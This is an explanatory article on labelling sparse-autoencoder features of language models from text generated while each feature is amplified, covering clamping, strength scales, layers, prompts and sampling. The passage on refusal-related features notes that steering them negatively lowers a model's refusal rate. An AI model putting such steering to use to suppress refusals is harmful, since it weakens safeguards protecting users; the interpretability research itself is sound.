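# Labelling a Language Model's Features from the Text They Produce When Amplified

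## Features, amplification and two ways to label a feature

A language model turns text into long lists of unlabelled numbers and computes with them. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such models, tries to break these numbers into parts that a person can recognise. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands or millions. Each direction, together with the number that measures how much of it is present, is a feature.

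An SAE's features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one corresponds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Because an SAE can have millions of features, researchers have another language model, called the explainer, write the labels. They usually show it passages on which the feature is active. Alternatively, they can artificially amplify the feature while the original model generates text, then ask the explainer what the resulting texts have in common.

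### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for every token and update it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

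Amplification is possible because each layer adds its output to the stream. A researcher can add their own vector at a middle layer, and later layers will read it just as they read the output of earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a layer actively deletes it.

The raw entries of these vectors are hard to interpret, and so are a model's neurons, the units inside its layers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

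It has two halves. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per feature, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$, $b_i$ and $b$ are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. If $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 2.3 on some token, the feature has activation 2.3 there, and if it is −0.7, the activation is zero and the feature is inactive. A feature is therefore active or inactive on a particular token in a particular context. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations whenever it is active. Raising $f_i(x)$ by $\delta$ moves $\hat{x}$ by exactly $\delta d_i$.

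Training penalises the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. In the classic design it also penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

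Neither penalty depends on what the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues point this out because it lets them use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check on their interpretations. It also means that training does not guarantee what that effect will be.

### Labels from activating passages

The standard method for labelling a feature from its activations needs a large amount of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran ten million tokens of a public training corpus through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and added the activation strengths. They then gave all of this to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked for a short interpretation. One feature was active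 on words like "return", "retreat" and "circle back", and Llama described it as covering words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

The labels depended on how the 40 passages were chosen. When the passages came only from the highest activations, the explainer tended to write a clear label that missed much of what the feature responds to at lower levels. It sometimes wrote a label too broad to be informative when the passages covered the whole range of activations.

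The choice of corpus also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that in an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, about 15% of the features in a layer were never active in their ten million tokens. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%. Templeton and colleagues' example passages included none of the assistant dialogues from Claude's fine-tuning, so features specific to such dialogue might not show up clearly.

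### What makes a feature fire and what it makes the model write

Even with perfect data, passages would show only when a feature is active, not what it does once active. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature could, in principle, respond consistently to something and yet have no function.

An SAE's arithmetic doesn't require the text that activates a feature to match the text the feature promotes. The encoder weights $w_i$ determine when the feature is active, the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it adds to the stream, and the later layers determine how that addition affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between a feature's input side and its output side. One feature in the paper is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance,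 but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two sides fit together because the feature promotes "war" in the places where English speakers use the word for commercial and social rivalry, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

Either label alone would be misleading. If someone trusted the activation-based label and amplified the feature to make the model talk about business competition, the model would write about battles. Someone who read only the amplified text might use the feature to detect discussion of war, and would find it active on reports of takeover bids.

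Some features are hard to describe from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It is active in contexts where such a word is likely to come next, and these are hard to summarise because they needn't share a topic. Paulo and colleagues argue that output descriptions should scale better for this reason. To describe such a feature from its inputs, an explainer has to approximate all the computation leading up to it, whereas from the output it only has to identify repeated mentions of reputation. The argument applies only to features whose effect on the output is simple.

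Many features aren't like that. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) contrast two features from Gemma 2 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. One, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". They found no recognisable steering effect from it at moderate strength, but at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as though the last word of the prompt had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, promotes words for hair but is most active on other words. At a suitable strength, it makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess.

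Arad and colleagues call the "primary" kind input features and the "hair" kind output features. They scored 100 random features per layer on both roles. Input features dominated the first half of the network and output features the last third, while features in the middle layers scored low on both. Amplifying a feature from an early layer may therefore produce text that reveals little about it, however carefully the experiment is run.

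Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen chat model. The feature's top passages suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements of the "as an AI" kind. When the feature was amplified, the model stopped producing disclaimers and wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent.

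Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features instead of amplifying them. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would all point the same way, but in Gemma-2-2B they rarely did. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Features that support an operation, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern, mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense, since what gets copied changes with the context. An opening like "I think" presumably gives a copying feature nothing to copy, so the amplified text is likely to be a poor guide to what the feature does.

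Labels based on activations still carry information about the output. Bricken and colleagues gave a language model labels that Claude had written from activations alone and had it guess which tokens each feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features, against 58% for neurons and 50% for chance. The features and neurons came from a one-layer model, where a feature's path to the output is short and nearly linear. In a deeper model, activations may be less closely linked to the output.

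### From checking labels to writing them

Researchers first read amplified text to check feature labels they already had. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to detect Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. To test whether the feature also caused the model to write Arabic, they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, "pinned" the feature at its highest observed value, and sampled a continuation. The prompt has an obvious continuation unrelated to Arabic, so any Arabic in the output had to come from the intervention. They also used pinned sampling on other features and report that the text matched their interpretations.

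Templeton and colleagues did the same in May 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and called it clamping. At every token, they split the residual-stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature for errors in code. Setting it high on a correct program led the model to invent an error message. Setting it to a negative value on a program with a bug led the model to predict the output the program would have had without the bug.

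These demonstrations are striking, but the researchers picked the features partly because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how often the text that activates a feature matches the text it produces when amplified. The researchers also always labelled the features before amplifying them. Introductions to the subject still follow this order. For example, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains how to name features from the training examples that activate them, and then how to amplify the one named "cats" to get more text about cats.

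Steered-text labelling reverses that order. The experimenter starts with a feature that nobody has named and proceeds in five steps:

1. **Amplify.** Push the feature above its natural level while the model runs, by adding more of its decoder direction to the stream.
2. **Prompt.** Give the model neutral prompts, openings such as "I think" that fix little about topic or style.
3. **Sample.** Let the model continue each prompt, and keep the results as steered text. Collect baseline text from the same prompts with no intervention.
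4. **Summarise.** Show the steered text to an explainer and ask for the common theme. The answer is the steered-text label.
5. **Check.** Ask a judge, a language model in the role of examiner, whether the label fits this feature's texts better than it fits others.

None of the steps needs a dataset of activating passages. This is most clearly useful for "dead" features, which no passage in a given dataset activates. They made up roughly 65% of Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. Some dead features do activate on text outside the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took dead features from Gemma-2 2B, built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes, and got 62% of the residual-stream features to activate.

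The method still depends on a dataset if the experimenter sets the amplification strength as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation, but there are other ways to set it. The method also doesn't always take less computation than using a dataset. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against steered text, they generated 12 continuations of up to 25 tokens per feature. At that rate, an SAE with 16,000 features would require up to about 5 million generated tokens, and one with 131,000 features up to about 39 million. Paulo and colleagues used a single pass over ten million tokens for all the features in an SAE.

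## How a feature is amplified and how strongly

Experimenters amplify a feature by either adding or clamping. They also choose how large a change to make, which layer and tokens to apply it to, and whether to try negative values. All these choices affect the text from which the explainer writes its label.

### Adding and clamping

Let $d$ be the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and let $x$ be the residual-stream vector on some token. Adding uses a fixed coefficient $c$:

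$$x' = x + c\,d$$

The push is the same on every token, whether or not the feature was already active there.

Clamping, the method that Templeton and colleagues used, fixes the activation that the feature ends up with. Suppose the activation is $a$ and the experimenter wants it to be $m$. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error that they add back to the SAE's reconstruction, the result is

$$x' = \hat{x} + (m-a)\,d + e = x + (m-a)\,d$$

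So clamping is also addition, with a coefficient that depends on the token. If $a = 2$ and $m = 20$, clamping adds $18d$. On a token where the feature is inactive, it adds $20d$. On a token where the activation is 25, it subtracts $5d$ and so weakens the feature. Adding with $c = 18$ would instead raise activations of 2, 0 and 25 to 20, 18 and 43.

On a neutral prompt the feature is usually inactive, so clamping it to 20 has the same effect as adding 20. Once the model has begun to write about the feature's theme, the feature tends to become active on its own. Clamping then adds less than 20, while the other method still adds the full 20.

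*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compared the two methods on SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Clamping did worse on average, though the gap was narrower in the larger model. The paper also tested clamping only where the activation was below the target, so that the intervention never weakened the feature, and found no significant difference. Its score measures whether an answer is fluent, follows an instruction and includes the concept, so it doesn't directly show which method gives better evidence for a label.

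The equality above holds only if the experimenter adds the error back to the edited reconstruction. Passing on the reconstruction alone also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, which may change the model's output even when $m = a$. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the change could be large.

The number $m$ is also easy to overinterpret. The SAE's encoder wouldn't necessarily compute an activation of 20 from the new vector $x'$, because the encoder has its own weights $w$. In the example above, if $w \cdot d = 0.7$, it would give $2 + 18 \times 0.7 = 14.6$. The push also affects other features. If another decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with $d$, then adding $18d$ moves the stream by about 7 along that direction.

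### Why the same coefficient doesn't suit every feature

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how much the required amplification varies between features. For each of 100 Gemma-2-2B-it features related to refusing harmful requests, they looked for the smallest coefficient on a fixed grid that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. It was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39 and 5 for 25. Twelve features did not produce that increase even at 20.

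Features with many close neighbours among the decoder directions tended to need less amplification. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the spillover, since some of the neighbours also promote refusal. The rank correlation was only −0.29 in this SAE and −0.55 at the same layer of the 9B model, so the decoder geometry can help predict which features will respond easily but can't be used to set the coefficient.

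Their search works because they knew which behaviour to count. Nobody knows that for an unlabelled feature, so steered-text labelling needs a scale that doesn't depend on the label. There are three common ones:

| Strength set by | Coefficient | Same for every feature | Varies between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak activation | $c = \alpha\, a_{\max}$ | Push relative to the feature's own recorded maximum | Push relative to the residual stream; effect on the output |
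| Activation norm | $c = \beta\, \overline{\lVert x \rVert}$ | Push relative to the typical length of the residual-stream vector | Push relative to the feature's own range; effect on the output |
| KL divergence | the $c$ that gives a target KL | Average change in next-token predictions | Size of the push, on either of the other scales |

### Multiples of the peak activation

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its assistant persona and the characters it plays. They added each feature at $\alpha$ times its highest activation over their dataset, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -2$. A feature that peaks at 30 is therefore added at strengths of 60 and −60.

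Templeton and colleagues express their clamped values in the same unit and typically try values between −10 and 10. They usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature in ordinary text is active alongside several related ones, whereas steering changes only that feature.

If a feature is already active, adding twice its peak activation amplifies it more than clamping it to twice the peak. On a token where the feature is at its peak of 30, adding takes it to 90 and clamping takes it to 60. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) includes tests that add one, two and five times the peak, with the caveat that these are displacements and do not set the activation to that value. If the decoder directions don't have length 1, the experimenter also has to multiply the activation by the direction's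 length to get the right displacement.

Setting the strength as a multiple of the feature's peak activation adjusts it to that feature's range, but the peak is only the highest value in one dataset. A single unusual passage can double it, and a dead feature has no peak. Danilov and colleagues call their fixed multiple a conventional heuristic. They draw conclusions from the direction and consistency of an effect and make no claims about how it depends on strength.

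### Fractions of the activation norm

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen choose the coefficient $c$ relative to the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector at the layer they steer. They swept $c$ up to ±1000 in Qwen3-1.7B, ±400 in Gemma-2-2B and ±10 in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean norms in these models were about 1577, 772 and 35, so the largest coefficients were 63%, 52% and 29% of the mean norm. Using Gemma's 400 in Llama would add a vector more than eleven times as long as the typical activation there.

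Qwen's mean norm of 1577 is an average over prompt tokens, including chat-format markers. Over the tokens that the model generates, the mean is about 840. A push of 1000 is therefore 63% of the mean norm on the prompt and 119% on the generated text, which is the part that the explainer reads.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a search over several of these settings. Scaling by the root mean square of the residual stream, a measure of its typical size, gave the highest average score from a language-model judge. A fixed coefficient more often produced very high-scoring texts, and the main experiments used one ($c = 5$). Which works better remains unclear, at least for the model and layer in those experiments.

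The norm can be computed without a record of where the feature was active, so this scale works for dead features. But it does not even out the differences that Khan and colleagues measured, because two features at the same layer are amplified by the same amount however sensitive the model is to each.

### A target KL divergence

The third scale measures what the push does to the model's predictions. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities without steering and $q$ its probabilities with steering. The KL divergence between them is

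$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\, \ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Then

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.392 + 0 - 0.139 = 0.253$$

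A KL divergence of about 0.25 can mean that a token with a 10% chance now has a 40% chance. The order matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ in the same example gives 0.331. Paulo and colleagues put the unsteered predictions first and average over prompts.

No formula gives the coefficient that produces a chosen KL divergence, so Paulo and colleagues find it for each feature by binary search. They stop when the average is within 10% of the target, which for a target of 0.25 means anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275. As an invented example, suppose the search begins with the range from 0 to 100:

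1. Try the midpoint, 50. The KL divergence is 0.90, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0 and 50.
2. Try 25. The result is 0.12, which is too low, so the answer lies between 25 and 50.
3. Try 37.5. The result is 0.34, again too high.
4. Try 31.25. The result is 0.24, and the search stops.

This assumes that a stronger push always changes the predictions more. Paulo and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't, and for those features the final value can miss the target by more than 10%.

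Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two target divergences, 0.25 and 0.5. For each target, they clamp the feature to one positive and one negative value, so every feature gets four strengths. They measure the divergence on a single next-token prediction, averaged over their open-ended prompts, so each trial takes little compute. But the model then writes up to 25 tokens, and each steered token becomes part of the context for the next. Two features with the same divergence on the first token may therefore be very different distances from the baseline by the last. Targets of 0.5 and 1 gave similar evaluation results on 800 features but more degenerate text, so they kept the lower pair.

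Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, had already used a close relative of this method. They scaled each steering vector until the model's cross-entropy loss, its average surprise at the actual next token, rose by 0.5. If the text comes from the unsteered model, the expected rise is exactly the KL divergence:

$$-\sum_t p(t)\ln q(t) + \sum_t p(t) \ln p(t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

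On text from another source the two numbers can differ, because a push may happen to improve some predictions.

Paulo and colleagues want a fixed KL divergence because they score labels on steered text, and amplifying any feature strongly enough makes its output trivially easy to describe. The drawback is that a feature with little influence on the output must be amplified more to change the predictions by the required amount. This may push the activations far from anything the model normally produces, and the text may then reflect that more than the feature.

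The choice between matching size and matching KL can change a result. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used small groups of SAE features to push a model from one grammatical form towards another, such as from "is" to "are". They built each push twice, once from the SAE encoder's activations and once from activations refitted by another method. They then rescaled the second push to match the first in either total length or KL divergence.

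On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's push flipped the model's preference 175 times. When Zhang and colleagues matched the refitted push to the encoder's push in length, it lost 11 of those flips and gained one elsewhere. When they matched the two in KL divergence, the refitted push reproduced every decision. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, however, the best match came from equalising the length separately on each token. The experiment compares two versions of a push along the same features, so it can't settle which scale is best for comparing different features. It suggests that experimenters should report more than the one number they matched. The peak ratio, the norm ratio and the KL divergence are all easy to compute for any steered text, except that dead features have no peak ratio.

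### Choosing the layer

Researchers train each SAE on activations from a particular place in the model, so choosing an SAE usually means choosing a layer. Amplifying a feature at a late layer leaves little later computation for it to influence. Danilov and colleagues had SAEs for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of Gemma-3-4B-IT but dropped layer 29, where only five blocks remained and steering had little effect on the text in preliminary tests. In Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues found that 3% of features failed to reach the refusal threshold at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36. A strong negative push on the late features did lower the refusal rate, so they seem to have needed a positive coefficient larger than any on the grid.

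Paulo and colleagues' results appear to conflict with this. Their labels for the effects of interventions scored higher in later layers, which they attributed to the shorter distance to the output. Two differences between the experiments probably explain the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each intervention to reach a target KL divergence, so they amplified late features as strongly as necessary. They also gave their explainer only the next tokens that became more likely, whereas Danilov and colleagues looked for changes in the voice and content of whole responses. A late feature can promote particular words, like the "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues describe, without changing much else.

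The kind of theme also depends on the layer. Among the features that Danilov and colleagues kept, those that introduced a concept such as animals or heavy machinery made up 2% at layer 9, 11% at layer 17 and 21% at layer 22. Features that changed the tone made up 5%, 21% and 18% at the same layers. These shares come from features that distinguish assistant, role-play and story text, so they may not hold for all the features in an SAE.

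### Choosing the tokens

Most of these experiments steer every token in both the prompt and the continuation. Paulo and colleagues start steering at the last token of the prompt, and the main experiments in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* steer only during generation.

Steering the prompt as well as the reply probably makes little difference when the prompt is as short as "I think". It can matter in a chat model, where even a short question comes wrapped in formatting tokens. Danilov and colleagues found four features at layer 9 that made the model drop a role and comment on the task as an assistant. In longer conversations this happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn, so steering the reply alone would not have revealed it. But steering the prompt can also change how the model interprets the prompt, and the theme of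 the text may then partly reflect a misreading.

Paulo and colleagues ignore activations on the first token because their SAEs weren't trained on that position. Clamping also needs to treat this token separately, because it requires a reliable value of $a$, which the SAE can't provide there.

### Pushing in the negative direction

The explainer can work out what a feature suppresses from text generated with a negative coefficient. An SAE with a ReLU never produces a negative activation, but an experimenter can still clamp the feature to $m = -20$, which adds $-20d$ on a token where the feature is inactive. Clamping to zero is much weaker. It adds $-a\,d$, which is zero on a neutral prompt that doesn't activate the feature, so the steered text is just baseline text.

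Another reason Danilov and colleagues prefer negative steering to removal is that an SAE often splits one concept across several features, and the model can recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected to.

Pushing a feature in the positive and negative directions need not produce opposite effects. Of the 92 features that made Danilov and colleagues' model write more vividly, 11 brought out the assistant's manner or made it comment on the task when pushed the other way, rather than just flattening the prose. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the useful sign also depended on the model. The Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" switched the model to a philosophical voice at +500, while a comparable Gemma feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" at −200.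 Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore try both signs and see where an effect appears.

Training never gives $-d$ a meaning of its own, so it seems safer to label the two sets of texts separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pool them when they test a label. Six of the 12 texts for each feature come from negative clamps, so a judge looking for what the feature promotes may find it only in the other six.

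## Which prompts are used and how many texts are sampled

Every steered text begins from a prompt, which would affect the text's topic and style even without amplification. An explainer that summarizes what a set of texts has in common may therefore describe the prompt instead of the feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues print six texts that show how this could happen. They amplified a Gemma-2 2B feature that promotes words about games and players, and had the model continue three openings: "I think", "The explanation is simple:" and "We". Both continuations of "We" introduce a group of people, one planning a night of bowling and one looking for new friends to play with. An explainer given only those two might label the feature "invitations to join a group". The other four texts introduce no group, but they also involve games. They are about a game's tutorial, its balance, an update and the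 football game FIFA 22.

### The prompt sets

The simplest choice is a single short opening. In 2024, Chalnev and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B continue "I think" 256 times at each steering strength and asked a judge how well the texts matched one of nine topics, such as weddings. They repeated the experiment with "Surprisingly," and got qualitatively similar results. This supports their comparison of steering methods, but it is weaker evidence that the opening doesn't matter for labelling. A judge who knows that the topic is weddings can ignore the opinionated tone that "I think" encourages, but an explainer doesn't know which part of the text matters.

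In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over repeated passes. To keep the prompt's topic, sentiment and style from affecting their steering scores, they wrote 50 short openings, drew five for each feature and averaged the results.

They credit this design to AxBench, although AxBench's main steering test uses instructions. Wu and colleagues took ten user requests per concept from a public test set for chat models and steered the model while it answered. Instructions resemble the ordinary use of a chat model, but each one sets a topic, so a steered answer to a request for a recipe will mention food whatever the feature does.

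Danilov and colleagues wrote twelve prompts in three sets of four. One set asks the assistant about itself, one gives the model a role, such as an elven archivist, and one asks for a story, such as one about the last robot on an abandoned space station. The sets match the three kinds of text from which they had selected their features. Their explainer reads all the results together.

Paulo and colleagues define their score for steered text as an average over a distribution of prompts, with one steered and one unsteered continuation of each. The experimenter can therefore sample prompts from any corpus.

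| Work | Prompts per feature | Steered texts per feature | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalnev and colleagues | "I think" | 256 at each strength | Compare steering methods |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Three openings | 12 (four strengths) | Test labels |
| Wu and colleagues | Ten instructions | 140 (14 strengths) | Compare steering methods |
| Wang and colleagues | Five openings from a pool of 50 | 5 at each strength | Compare steering across models and layers |
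| Danilov and colleagues | Twelve in three sets | 72 (two strengths, three samples) | Write labels |
| Paulo and colleagues | A sample from a distribution | One per prompt | Score labels |

Most of these prompt sets come from experiments that already had a label or a target concept. Those experiments needed prompts that wouldn't distort a score, which are easier to find than prompts that won't mislead an explainer.

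Even the openings in Wang and colleagues' pool aren't entirely neutral. "Once upon a time," starts a fairy tale and "Studies indicate that" starts a science report. About a dozen of the 50 express surprise or disbelief, such as "I was shocked to learn that" and "Nobody expected that". If an experimenter draws five different openings at random for each feature, about one feature in twelve will get three or more that express surprise or disbelief. For those features, "surprising revelations" would be a natural but wrong label. Averaging over openings doesn't remove the problem, because each feature gets a different draw. Using the same openings for every feature would remove it, because a theme that comes from the prompts would then appear in every feature's texts and in the baseline.

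### Themes that recur and themes that need a context

A theme that recurs across unrelated prompts probably comes from the feature. For example, Danilov and colleagues amplified a feature they labelled "body parts" on two prompts that have nothing to do with anatomy. When they asked the model to introduce itself, it compared itself to part of a torso. When they told it to play an elven archivist, the character worked in the archives of the "Upper Torse" and complained of aching finger joints.

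The same test can miss a feature that acts only in a particular context. Danilov and colleagues found one that is active in nearly all their role-play texts and requested stories but in only 8% of the assistant's ordinary replies. In their printed examples, amplifying it turned the robot story from third-person narration into the robot's own account but barely changed the assistant's introduction of itself. An experimenter who used only prompts that elicit ordinary replies would probably have concluded that the feature does nothing.

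Their results also give some idea of how often effects carry over from one kind of prompt to another. They looked at the tone and concept features that characterise the role-play personas and the assistant, and checked whether each had a consistent effect on the assistant prompts:

| Layer | Tone features with a consistent effect | Concept features with a consistent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% |
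| 17 | 94% | 92% |
| 22 | 94% | 71% |

The layer 9 figures are based on very few features. In the late layer, more than a quarter of the concept features had no consistent effect when the model spoke as itself. Features tied to the assistant were more restricted. Of the eleven that bring out its habits or its identity as an AI, eight affected the assistant and the personas but not the characters in stories.

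These figures probably understate the problem, because Danilov and colleagues had already discarded the features whose effects depended most on context. They sorted the 72 texts into six groups, one for each prompt set and steering direction, and kept a feature only if at least ten of the twelve texts in at least two groups showed the effect. A feature that changes only stories, and only when amplified, would be discarded. Of the features they kept, they classed 21% to 26% per layer as indistinct, meaning that the effects differed between groups or weren't pronounced enough to classify.

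When a feature produces nothing recognisable from a single prompt, the experimenter can't tell why. Chalnev and colleagues steered with the SAE feature for London, and the model never mentioned London when prompted with "I think", even at high strengths. The feature may need a context in which a city is a plausible next word, or it may detect London without making the model more likely to mention it. Texts from several kinds of prompt would help to tell these explanations apart.

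Some context-bound features show an effect outside their context, but a label based on that effect can be incomplete. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Amplifying it makes the model write the digits of years, so a label based on the steered text would be "years" and would omit that the feature normally completes a date.

One remedy is to take real passages in which the feature is active and cut each one at the first active token. Such passages would give Paulo and colleagues' "reputation" feature, for example, a natural place to act. This has three costs:

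- The experimenter needs a dataset of activating passages again, which rules out dead features.
- The explainer may label the passages' shared topic. The steered-text label then stops being independent of the activation-based one.
- The feature is already active at the cut, so the unsteered continuation may show the same theme and leave less of a difference to find.

A reasonable compromise is to start with varied neutral openings and use passages only for features that show nothing on them.

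### Text length

The texts in these experiments are short. Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the model write up to 25 tokens, Wang and colleagues up to 30, and Chalnev and colleagues up to 32, which is a sentence or two. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 128.

A 25-token text is long enough to show that a feature promotes words about epidemics, but it is much less likely to show a change in paragraphing, since it rarely has a second paragraph. This could matter for many features, as Danilov and colleagues classed 23% to 32% of the features they kept in each layer as structural, a group that covers paragraphing, punctuation and grammar. As with their counts of tone and concept features, the share may differ in a whole SAE.

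A theme has more room to appear in longer texts, but they take more compute and degenerate more often. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose text length and amplification strength together, balancing a visible effect against the risk of text too broken to judge.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses tokens. The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At temperature 1 it samples from its original probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

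Suppose a feature raises the probability of "war" at some point from 1% to 20%, while "the" stays at 40%. At temperature 0 the model writes "the" every time, so the feature's effect doesn't show. At temperature 1 it writes "war" in about one text in five, but a single text can also contain an odd word by chance.

For each prompt and strength, Danilov and colleagues generate one text at temperature 0 and two at temperature 1 with different random seeds. With twelve prompts and two strengths, this makes 72 steered texts. They trust an effect only if it appears at both temperatures, to check that it is reproducible and not caused by always choosing the most likely token.

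Sampling more texts reduces the chance of labelling a feature with a theme it didn't cause. Suppose that three in ten texts would show a certain theme even if the feature weren't amplified. The chance that three texts out of three show it is 2.7%, which would happen for about 1,800 features in an SAE with 65,536. The chance that at least ten out of twelve show it is about 0.02%, or about 14 features. The real risk is higher, because an explainer picks the theme after reading the texts and because texts from the same prompt aren't independent.

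That dependence is a reason to prefer more prompts to more samples of each. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate the share of texts that show a theme, using $p$ prompts and $s$ samples per prompt. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between samples from one prompt. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{p\,s}$$

Extra samples shrink only the second term. With invented values of $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$, the standard error is:

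| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total texts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | 0.07 |

In this example, 256 continuations of "I think" are hardly better than 36, because the extra texts would make the estimate more precise for "I think" but leave it a poor estimate for prompts in general. The choice of strength can also depend too much on one prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues match the KL divergence only on average, so a feature could reach the target of 0.25 with divergences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 on their three openings. Most of the visible effect would then come from the third opening.

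### What the texts cost

Danilov and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features at each layer. At 72 texts per feature, steering every feature in one of these SAEs would take about 4.7 million texts. They generated far fewer because they filtered the features first. The 529 features that passed every selection step, across three layers, account for about 38,000 texts. The baseline adds only 36 unsteered texts, which are reused for every feature.

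Generating millions of texts is feasible with a small model. Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each of an SAE's 16,384 features, or 14.7 million in total. But they ran the texts back through the SAE to measure which features had become more active, so no explainer had to read them.

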